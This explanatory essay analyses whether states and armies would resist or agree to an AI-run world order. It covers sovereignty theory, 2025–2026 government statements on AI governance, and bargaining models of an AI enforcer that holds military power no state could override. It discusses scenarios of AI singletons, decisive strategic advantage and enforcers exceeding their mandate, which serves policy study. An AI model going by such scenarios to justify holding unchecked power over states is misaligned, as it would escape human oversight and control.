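# Would nation states and their armies block or enable an AI-run world order?

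## What an AI-run world order would be, and why armies matter to it

An AI-run world order is a hypothetical arrangement in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and not only the people who use them, make or enforce the final decisions in at least one domain of world politics, such as the use of armed force. Today, almost two hundred states divide the Earth's land among them, most keep armies, and no higher authority can make them obey. People have proposed creating such an authority since ancient times. The prospect of very capable AI has renewed interest in the idea, partly because AI might hold states to their promises where human institutions could not, and partly because armies may come to consist largely of machines. Predicting whether states and their armies would block such an order or help create it is separate from judging whether the order would be good.

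Much depends on how capable AI becomes, and how fast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work; superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines AGI more exactly, as AI that outperforms 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of progress fit into a few years or less. The paper expects one because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once the two are similar in size, their sum should rise sharply. To show what this would mean for governments, the paper imagines the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile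 Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The argument assumes that present growth continues until AI matches people and beyond, which nobody can check in advance. Only some routes to an AI-run order would need such an explosion.

### Sovereignty, force and anarchy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* reduces the many historical versions of the idea to "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command that others acknowledge, based for example on a constitution or international law. A bandit with a rifle can force people to obey but has no such right. A sovereign's authority is supreme because no higher power can overrule it, whereas a police chief or a provincial government gives orders but also answers to someone else. A state can be sovereign in some matters and not in others. Many members of the European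 Union still have the last word on their own defence, but no longer on their currency or trade policy.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state by its means rather than its purposes, as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. Under such a monopoly, only the state may use armed force or license others to use it. A bank guard, for example, carries a gun because the state allows it. Weber argued that rulers need weapons and a staff who will obey to keep this monopoly. He thought that pay and honour, and the fear of losing them, ultimately tied the staff to the ruler. An army is thus an instrument of the government, but it is made up of many people who might refuse to obey.

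There is no such monopoly between states. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. The term does not imply disorder, since states trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. One school of theorists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) associates with Hedley Bull, holds that states form a society with its own norms even though nobody governs it. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, for instance, forbids states to attack one another's territorial integrity or political independence, but nobody can reliably make a strong state comply.

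Suppose a world authority had a parliament, a court and excellent laws, but no forces that could defeat those of its larger members. If its court ordered a powerful country to leave a disputed province and the country refused, the authority could condemn it, or ask other members to stop trading with it or to send troops. The result would depend on what governments with armies decided to do, and the offender might be strong enough to wait them out. The authority's rulings would bind a great power only for as long as that power consented. The League of Nations was in this position. It had no army of its own and relied on the great powers, which were reluctant to lend theirs. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre had tried to solve this problem in 1713 by proposing a federation of European princes who would jointly take up arms against any prince who defied it, but the forces would still have belonged to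 the princes.

An authority that rules without consent must be able to defeat or disable any army that might resist it, unless no such army is left. It could also compel a good deal of obedience by controlling the world's supply of food or computer chips. But a state with an army can use force to back its refusal and, as a last resort, try to take what it needs.

### World government, global governance and the singleton

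World government is a single authority over all humanity that makes rules and can enforce them. In 1946, Albert Einstein described one that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision, under a constitution that the governments and nations had approved. It would also have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". Without control of those weapons, it would be as powerless as the court described above. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, gave a fuller list of minimum features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: a third party settles every dispute with a binding decision; states and regions disarm completely; a global legislature can enforce its laws; and there is some central leadership. Falk listed these features to argue that the world could do better without a world government.

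Global governance, which already exists, is looser than world government. It consists of rules and institutions that coordinate states without an authority above them. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who prefers it to world government, envisions regulators, judges and legislators working in networks with their foreign counterparts, and she describes the result as regulation "without coercion". The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, committed states to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Each government acted under its own laws, with no world police to close factories.

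The third term, singleton, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could be a singleton, but Bostrom also counted a moral code that everybody had adopted and enforced on one another. His most relevant example is a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart and hardly anybody noticed, because it confined itself to guaranteeing security or some other minimal task of government.

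Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was that political units have grown over time, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances. He was right to call the question open, because the last step in that series is weaker than the earlier ones. A regional alliance does not usually take over its members' armies.

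These concepts can apply separately from each other, and they can apply without AI. A dictator who ruled the planet through human soldiers would head a singleton with no AI in it. If states let an AI system give final rulings in their trade disputes but kept their armies and the option of leaving, they would have a modest AI-run order but not a singleton.

### What "AI-run" can mean

The phrase "AI-run world order" covers very different roles for AI, and a state that would accept one might fight to avoid another. These roles are easier to compare under a single rule. Suppose that all states have agreed not to invade their neighbours, and that a large state then moves several armoured divisions up to the border of a small one.

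In the mildest case, AI advises human rulers. A president might ask an AI system what would happen if the army invaded a neighboring state, and could still order the invasion if the system predicted it would fail. The state has given up no authority, because the decision is still the president's. But a ruler who has followed the system's advice for years, and no longer has staff able to check it, may have less freedom in practice than they formally hold.

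AI might instead monitor the treaty. The parties give a common system access to satellite images, rail traffic and perhaps sensors inside military bases, and the system reports the movement of the divisions to everyone within the hour. The large state can no longer move them secretly or call the movement an exercise. But it still has its army, and it can throw out the sensors, dispute the report or invade in full view. This is still global governance, with better monitoring, because the other governments decide how to respond.

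The third role is enforcement. The system commands its own weapons and destroys or disables the divisions when they cross, whatever any president would prefer. An AI enforcer, meaning an AI system with enough military power to hold states to an agreement, takes away a state's final authority over war against its neighbours. The state also couldn't regain that authority by force, because the enforcer would stop it. Yet it could still set its taxes, run its schools and courts, and choose its own form of government. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes an AI singleton with a monopoly on hard power (military force) "though not necessarily other aspects of the future". So an order can hold all the military power in the world and still leave most matters to states. States could keep control of trade while giving up defence, roughly the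 reverse of the European Union, whose members pooled trade and kept defence.

That restraint might not be stable, because no one outside could stop the enforcer from enforcing more than the parties had agreed. It would depend entirely on how the enforcer was built. Even a single rule needs interpretation. Someone would have to decide whether troops count as invaders if one of two rival governments has invited them, or whether a raid that lasts an afternoon counts as an invasion. If the system that commands the weapons also decides such questions, it is already making some policy.

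At the far end of the range, AI decides policy in general, including where borders run, who owes compensation to whom, whether the ban on invasion has exceptions, and what to do about migration, energy and taxes. A large state still has a flag and a capital, but its officials administer the AI's decisions much as provincial officials administer those of a national government.

Only enforcement and general rule count as an AI-run order as defined above, because in the two milder roles people still make and carry out the final decisions. Armies start to matter when AI moves from monitoring to enforcement. Until then, a government that regrets the arrangement can ignore it, and its army protects its freedom to do so.

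### Governance of AI and governance by AI

Public debate on AI and world politics is mostly about how governments should regulate the technology, rather than how AI might govern people. *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between 'Governance of AI' and 'Governance by AI'* (Erman and Furendal, 2023) separates two ideas that are easily confused: governance of AI, in which people make rules for AI systems, and governance by AI, in which AI systems help make or apply rules for people.

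*Network architecture for global AI policy*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists several efforts already under way to govern AI: European Union legislation on "high-risk" applications, a binding framework convention that the Council of Europe opened in 2024, and the beginnings of a scientific panel at the United Nations. None of these gives a machine any authority over a state, and they largely don't cover military uses of AI. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China.

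A state may reject international rules on AI and still gradually come to be governed by AI, without anyone in its government choosing that. For example, a government might refuse every treaty on military AI because it believes foreigners should not limit its defences. To keep up with its rivals, it buys a system that identifies incoming missiles, then one that ranks targets, then one that runs all of its air defence, because human officers have become too slow. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) describes states that seek sovereign control over AI infrastructure and also stand to gain power from AI in the domains of violence, markets and rights. Owning the data centres protects such a state against a foreign owner, but doesn't determine how much its own officials still decide.

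Drift toward AI control within separate states would not create a world order, because each system would still serve one government against the others. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that a world order might form if the systems that leaders already trust with critical functions also negotiated between the states, and that these systems might end up enforcing what they negotiated. A government could instead support strict governance of AI to prevent an AI-run order, though it might then want an AI monitor to check that its rivals were complying.

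### Four views of what states would do

Predictions about how states and their armies would behave fall into four groups, which can overlap. The first is that states would refuse an AI-run order, because each guards its supreme authority and none would arm a body it could not resist. The second, which *Freeing Thucydides* defends, is that states would create such an order by agreement, because an AI enforcer could hold them to promises they would later gain by breaking (the commitment problem). This could also resolve the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety makes others less safe, and one that disarms alone invites attack. In the third, set out in Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible, and becomes the world's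 government in fact. The fourth is that automated armies would remove the soldiers and officers who could refuse orders, and on whose obedience every ruler has so far depended.

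## The view that states would refuse

The governments that lead in AI still publicly defend their final authority. The refusal view holds that they would refuse to give it up whoever was in office, because no government could be sure of taking back the arms it gave to an outside authority, and many people at home could stop it from handing them over. The theorists who first made this case had human world rulers in mind, so some of their premises apply to an AI ruler better than others do.

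### Hobbes, Kant and Waltz

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler live in a condition of war. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so everyone has reason to fear the others and to strike first. People can't rely on promises, because nobody can enforce them. Nobody farms or builds much, since anyone might take the harvest or the house. Hobbes concluded that people should submit to a sovereign strong enough to punish those who break the peace.

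He observed that kings stand in the same relation to each other, watching one another like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies beyond them. Yet he never asked for a ruler over kings, though his argument seems to call for one. His reason was that by staying armed, kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", so their rivalry does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler. A French farmer could plough and sell his grain behind a guarded frontier even when his king was on bad terms with Spain. The farmer already had the security that made a sovereign worth obeying, and a ruler over kings would have added much less. Spinoza, in his unfinished *Political Treatise* (1677), added that states can live without a master more easily than people can, because a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, whereas a state can keep a guard at all hours.

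Hobbes's argument depends on how much ordinary people suffer from rivalry between states, and that can change. Armed rulers did not always protect their subjects' industry even in his time. He published the argument three years after the end of the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people in the German lands. Today, frontier forts would not stop a nuclear missile. If AI made war between states as ruinous for ordinary people as Hobbes thought life without a sovereign was, his reasoning would support a common ruler.

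Immanuel Kant was more worried about what the common ruler would become. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that it is rational for states, like individuals, to give up their lawless freedom and form a state of nations that eventually includes everyone. But he thought that states do not want this, so he settled for a league that would prevent war without being able to coerce its members. He feared the alternative, in which one power would absorb the rest. Laws, he argued, weaken as a government extends its reach, so a universal monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of good, and finally collapse into anarchy. Kant did not spell out each step, but he probably meant that a ruler whose laws are weak in distant provinces will use force there instead, and that the provinces will break away once only force holds them.

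Kant's ruler governed through letters, governors and soldiers on foot. An AI system that could watch every border at once and act within minutes would lose much less control with distance, so the collapse Kant predicted might never come. That gives a government more reason to refuse, since a despotism that did not decay would never return the powers it took. But an enforcer with a single rule, such as a ban on invasion, would not have to administer distant provinces, so Kant's objection applies less to it. In the same passage, Kant wrote that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world. This is awkward for the view that states would refuse, because it implies that they would accept a world empire if it were their own.

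Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states cannot let a central agency manage their affairs unless it can protect them. The stronger the members are, and the more they threaten one another, the more power the agency needs. But the more power it has, the more each member stands to gain by controlling it, and to lose if a rival does. Waltz concluded that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

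If the United States, China and India agreed to build a joint force able to defeat any one of them, whoever chose its commanders would control the strongest army on Earth. Each government would try to settle the appointments in its favour before the force was ready, and one that expected to fail would have a reason to fight while its own army could still match the others. This could happen even if none of them wanted conquest. A common government would not guarantee peace once it existed, either. Waltz pointed out that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside states, and that estimates of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion run as high as 20 million.

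If the enforcer were an AI, states would compete over its training, instructions and hardware, and over the engineers with access to them, rather than over appointments. A government that secretly altered the system could gain the kind of control that would otherwise take a coup. States might avoid this if they could build an enforcer that none of them could capture, and the case for an agreed order rests on that hope. Waltz may also have overstated the danger, because states willing to fight a war for control of the enforcer may not be willing to fight a nuclear one. Still, his argument holds up better than Hobbes's or Kant's when AI replaces human rulers. More destructive weapons weaken Hobbes's argument and faster communication weakens half of Kant's, but more capable AI strengthens Waltz's by making a central force more valuable to whoever controls it.

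### Vetoes at home

Even a head of government who wanted to join an armed world authority would need other people's consent. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can defeat one in a full chamber. In March 1920, 49 senators voted for the Treaty of Versailles, which would have brought the country into the League of Nations, and 35 voted against. It failed by seven votes, although the League had no army. A treaty that placed American forces under permanent outside command would probably also need a constitutional amendment, which 13 of the 50 states could block. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override the Constitution.

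Other democracies have similar barriers. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a democratic state must keep control of certain matters, including the use of military force, and that Germany could join a European federal state only if its people adopted a new constitution. The Irish government may not enter a common European defence unless voters first amend the constitution in a referendum. The French parliament stopped a planned European army in 1954.

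Rulers who face no such votes have other reasons for caution. China's army answers to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and is the party's last means of staying in power. Chinese leaders could commit faster than an American president could, but they would give up protection against their own citizens as well as against foreigners.

All these vetoes work best against a single, visible transfer of power. An American president can make many executive agreements without the Senate, and no parliament has to ratify the purchase of a targeting system.

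Public opinion is less hostile to world government than the legal barriers might suggest. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli, 2024) reports survey experiments conducted with about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. The experiments randomly varied how a world government was described. Opinion was divided when the description left its character open. Support rose significantly when it was described as democratic or as focused on global issues, and large majorities then favoured it in almost every country. The exception was the United States, where a majority opposed nearly every version.

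That exception matters because no armed world authority could form by agreement without American consent. But the experiments are weak evidence about an AI-run order. Respondents were judging a government of people, in a hypothetical question with no consequences for them, and many approved only when that government was democratic. An AI enforcer that answered to no electorate would not meet that condition.

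### What governments said in 2025 and 2026

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated this position at a summit in New Delhi the following February, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Boston Global Forum, *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He opened that speech by recalling that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

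Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 and said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so he was ruling out international control of present systems as well as future ones. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that he warned against letting international dialogue "drift towards global governance" and saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He added that American representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* carried the same quotations.

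Kratsios objected to authority above the state but did not rule out national law or talks. President Trump made a similar distinction in November. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he also told a reporter that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

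China's diplomats use the phrase that Kratsios rejects. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on the global governance of AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). The next day, he praised the UN's new dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel as a significant step (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). A year later, at the meeting where Kratsios spoke, China's ambassador Fu Cong asked for a global framework with broad support and for the UN to be the main channel. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had initiated in Shanghai, and called it the first intergovernmental body on AI.

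Fu combined this with a firm defence of sovereignty. He said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, and that nobody should force countries to pick sides. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, covers both parts of the speech. Fu also accused unnamed great powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). His support for global governance is consistent with his defence of sovereignty, since global governance in the theorists' sense leaves each state free to decline, and nothing in the speech implies a body that could overrule Beijing.

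China has also declined to slow down. Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, says its government regards calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to lock in technological dominance. The evidence for this is partly indirect. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they could proceed carefully. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" disrupt global AI governance, which criticized his framing but did not mention speed. But one side could hardly accept a slowdown openly meant to preserve the other's lead. American politicians reason in much the same way. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation would lose the race to China, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there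 were to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

Governments in the middle have asked for more. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The statement's 22 signatories represent 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some reports count more countries, and a former official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), writing in IPS Journal, attributes the statement to Finland, Norway and "more than 20 other countries". The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,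 enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Such an institution could call a meeting, but it would have no forces and no stated power to punish. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, he would like it to sit within the UN but wants to leave that open, so that nobody rejects it for that reason alone. The signatories did not ask for a pause, yet Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at the launch. Other states could found an agency without the United States and China, but its inspectors would have no right to enter laboratories in those two countries, which lead the field.

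The experts and company heads who addressed the Security Council that week did not propose a world authority either. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards and rapid reporting of incidents, and that Amodei asked for narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for much stricter control, urged every national government to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that governments, researchers and companies meeting in Paris on 9 November pledged to test the most powerful models and share warnings.

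The governments that disagree about global governance agree that people must stay in control of AI. The 22 signatories wrote this into their text, Fu asked that humans always make the final decision on military uses, and Trump's officials use similar language. Many more governments therefore officially reject an AI-run order than reject a world authority. In these statements, no government proposes arming an AI system and obeying it.

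### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two leading powers, the United States and China, talk to each other about AI, but the results show how little authority they are willing to share. After a summit in May 2026, China announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue, but the White House did not confirm it at the time. In late September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

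Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Triolo said the channel would work only if each government first required companies to report serious incidents, and the two then agreed on how serious an incident must be before they told each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relationship. He argued that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

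The November meeting supports McGuire's estimate. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days later, the incident mechanism was still not working and officials relied mostly on direct contact, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

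In the same week, the United States and nine partners announced a pact to protect AI supply chains, and China's Foreign Ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The main result on AI was an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions. Bessent described it on television, but no written statement after the talks contained it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

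A hotline and an oral understanding do not constrain either army. Each government can ignore a warning, withhold one, or claim that the understanding never covered the case at hand. Both arrangements help avoid accidents, and states that meant to keep all their authority could easily accept them.

### How far a refusal reaches

A state can block any AI-run order that requires its consent. An AI enforcer created by treaty would need American and Chinese consent, because either state could otherwise keep an army outside the agreement and threaten everyone inside it. Judging by the record of 2025 and 2026, neither is close to agreeing. The same record is much weaker evidence that states could prevent an order imposed without their consent. Kenya and Moldova are as free as the United States to refuse to sign a treaty, but refusing would not protect them from attack. Whether other states could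 resist a leading power depends on their weapons, especially nuclear weapons, and on how far ahead the leader is.

The American refusal ("totally rejects") is strong evidence against an agreed world order but almost no evidence against an imposed one. Kratsios based his case partly on the claim that the United States leads in the technology, and Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. A government that expects to win has good reason to reject limits on the winner, but it might be content with a world order that it ran itself, as Kant's remark about rulers suggests.

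A government that rejects outside rules also remains free to hand its own decisions to machines. One week after Kratsios's speech, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had called military AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A promise to keep humans involved does not specify how much they must understand before they approve a recommendation.

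Weaker states could end up with AI in their governments that they don't control. In June 2026, leaders of the Group of Seven large democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for international oversight and also joined the American supply-chain pact in November. Such countries may find it easier to refuse a world authority than their AI supplier.

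Governments can also change their minds. The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal recalls that states quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and an AI disaster might have a similar effect. But states did not have to give up their armies to create that agency. The American statements come from one administration, and a later president might be friendlier to the UN and willing to join the kind of inspectorate Stubb wants. Waltz's argument would still apply to that president once the inspectorate asked for weapons.

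## The view that states would set it up by agreement

No government has ever been able to join an armed authority that its rivals could not capture or ignore. Supporters of the agreement view think AI could make one possible. They expect each state, still acting out of self-interest, to conclude that a binding settlement would serve it better than its own army does, even if the settlement took away its freedom to make war.

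### Arms that make nobody safer

Two neighbouring states can get into an arms race even when neither wants the other's land. One buys long-range missiles in case of an attack. The other can see the missiles but not the intention behind them, so it buys missiles of its own, and bombers that could destroy the first state's launchers. The first state now faces a real threat and buys more. Both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. A state can't escape it by disarming on its own, because it would then depend on a promise that its neighbour could break without risk.

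Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have an advantage over defenders and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a data centre that designs missile interceptors one month can design missiles the next, and it would look the same from a satellite.

### Wars that both sides would rather settle

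The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains war, since two frightened governments could still negotiate. War destroys lives and property, so states that end a war by dividing a province would both have been better off agreeing to the same division beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements.

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they went to war, A would win the whole territory with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. On average, war gives A 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and B 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both. For example, a 60/40 split leaves each of them 10 better off than war would.

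Fearon described three ways in which bargaining can fail. First, states know things about their own strength that others don't, and they have reasons to bluff. If B wrongly believes it has a 0.7 probability of winning, it expects 60 from war and demands at least that much, while A demands at least 50, so no division can satisfy both. Second, the stake may be hard to divide, like a holy city, although the state that keeps it can usually compensate the other with money or land. Third, the two sides may face a commitment problem, in which they find a division they both like but cannot bind themselves to it.

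Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced many such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose A is growing so fast that in a few years it would win with probability 0.9. War would then give A 80, so A would accept no less in peace, leaving B at most 20. Even if A sincerely promises today to keep the 60/40 split forever, nothing would stop it from demanding more later. B can expect 30 from war now but at most 20 from peace, so it attacks, although it will probably lose.

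| Outcome | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 50 | 30 |
| Peace now, new division after the shift | at least 80 | at most 20 |
| War after the shift | 80 | 0 |
| Binding 60/40 split | 60 | 40 |

The Greek historian Thucydides similarly attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies this logic to a state about to build a superweapon. A rival might gladly pay that state never to use the weapon, but has no reason to believe the state would keep its word.

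A could try to prevent war by giving B more in advance. Suppose the territory yields its value over many years, and A gives B everything the territory yields before the shift, plus 20% of the rest. If one-eighth of the value arrives before the shift, B gets 12.5 early and 17.5 later, which equals the 30 it could expect from war. This assumes that the losses from a later war would shrink in proportion to what was left to fight over. A can offer this if its rise is slow. If the shift comes before B has received an eighth of the value, A cannot offer enough even by giving up everything it has at the time. An intelligence explosion might change the balance of power within a year or two.

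*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals in that situation without an enforcer. A president could publicly promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival. Breaking the promise would damage America's reputation, but an aggressive government might accept that damage in exchange for overwhelming power, so it could make the same promise and break it later. American voters might not punish it for deceiving a foreign rival. Other governments would also have to guess who would be president when the United States gained that power, and how it would change even a well-meaning president.

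Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very difficult if everyone knows that the United States will gain such power alone, and easier if rivals are unsure. The example supports this. Suppose B keeps its 40 unless the shift happens. If B thinks the chance of the shift is 50%, it expects 30 from waiting, the average of 40 and 20, which is the same as it expects from war. If it thinks the chance is lower, waiting is better. So a commitment problem leads to war only when a state is fairly confident that it is about to fall behind.

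### What an enforcer would change

An AI enforcer would let A make a promise that B could believe. Once the 60/40 split is in force, A gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 0.7, because at 0.7 it would expect 100 × 0.7 − 10 = 60 from a war, which is what it already has. An enforcer that always fights for the side under attack therefore has to keep A's chance at 0.7 or lower, but does not have to be able to crush A. If A keeps growing, the enforcer must either grow with it or limit its growth. This is one reason an enforcer that only guarded borders would probably not be enough. It might also have to control how fast states develop AI.

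A is less certain to sign than B. With the enforcer, A gets 60. Without it, A gets 50 if B attacks now, but can wait and take 80 or more if B hesitates. On these numbers, A does better to sign only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to attack. Both sides do prefer a binding split to war, but A could also hope to get through the dangerous period without either.

Patell and Guest note that published assessments of the risk of preventive war over AI range from high (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues) to low (Zachary Burdette and colleagues). A leading state that believes the risk is low has less reason to accept an enforcer. But a rival might also reduce the leading state's lead without a war, by sabotaging its data centres or stealing its AI models, which gives the leading state another reason to settle.

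### From bargaining machines to a permanent settlement

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026) builds on Fearon and Powell, and credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The essay predicts that sustained competition for control of the future will end either with one state or other actor outgrowing the rest, or with none of them sure of winning and all preferring to give up their military power in exchange for whatever they can get. It argues that states have not done this before because they had no enforcer that could detect and punish cheating. The enforcer would also have to receive secrets safely, since a state that reveals its true strength to a rival may lose by doing so.

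First, AI systems would construct the deal, and people would not have to understand its details. If a government forbade its systems to bargain, its leaders could still negotiate directly or use other systems, unless the government had already bound itself irreversibly against making deals. Opposed goals would not necessarily prevent agreement either. If A and B both want the whole territory and refuse to divide it, they can hold a lottery in which A wins with probability 0.6. On average that gives A 60 and B 40, which is again better than war. But the loser would still have an army when it had to hand over the territory, so a lottery needs an enforcer as much as a division does.

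The essay recognises one exception, agents that value each other's losses for their own sake, and calls it contrived. It is less contrived among states, because a government that cares about being the leading power cares about its rank, and it can rise only if another falls. If A minds B's gains half as much as it values its own, then the 60/40 split is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A, while war is worth 50 − 15 = 35. A still prefers the split, but by 5 instead of 10. If A minded B's gains as much as it valued its own, it would be indifferent. Many theorists of international relations think that great powers behave somewhat like this, so the room for agreement may be smaller than it looks.

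Each side would also have to check what the other's machines were doing. Neither can tell what an AI model will do by reading its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and one side could sabotage a system that the two trained together. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that states need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. Capable AI systems could inspect each other, train a common successor, or place weights under joint custody. Whether this would satisfy an army that had to rely on it when disarming is a technical question that nobody has answered yet.

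In the second step, leaders come to trust the systems. According to the essay, this would follow from automation, because the advice to settle would come from systems that a president already relied on every day. Those systems could explain why settling was better than being outgunned in a few months.

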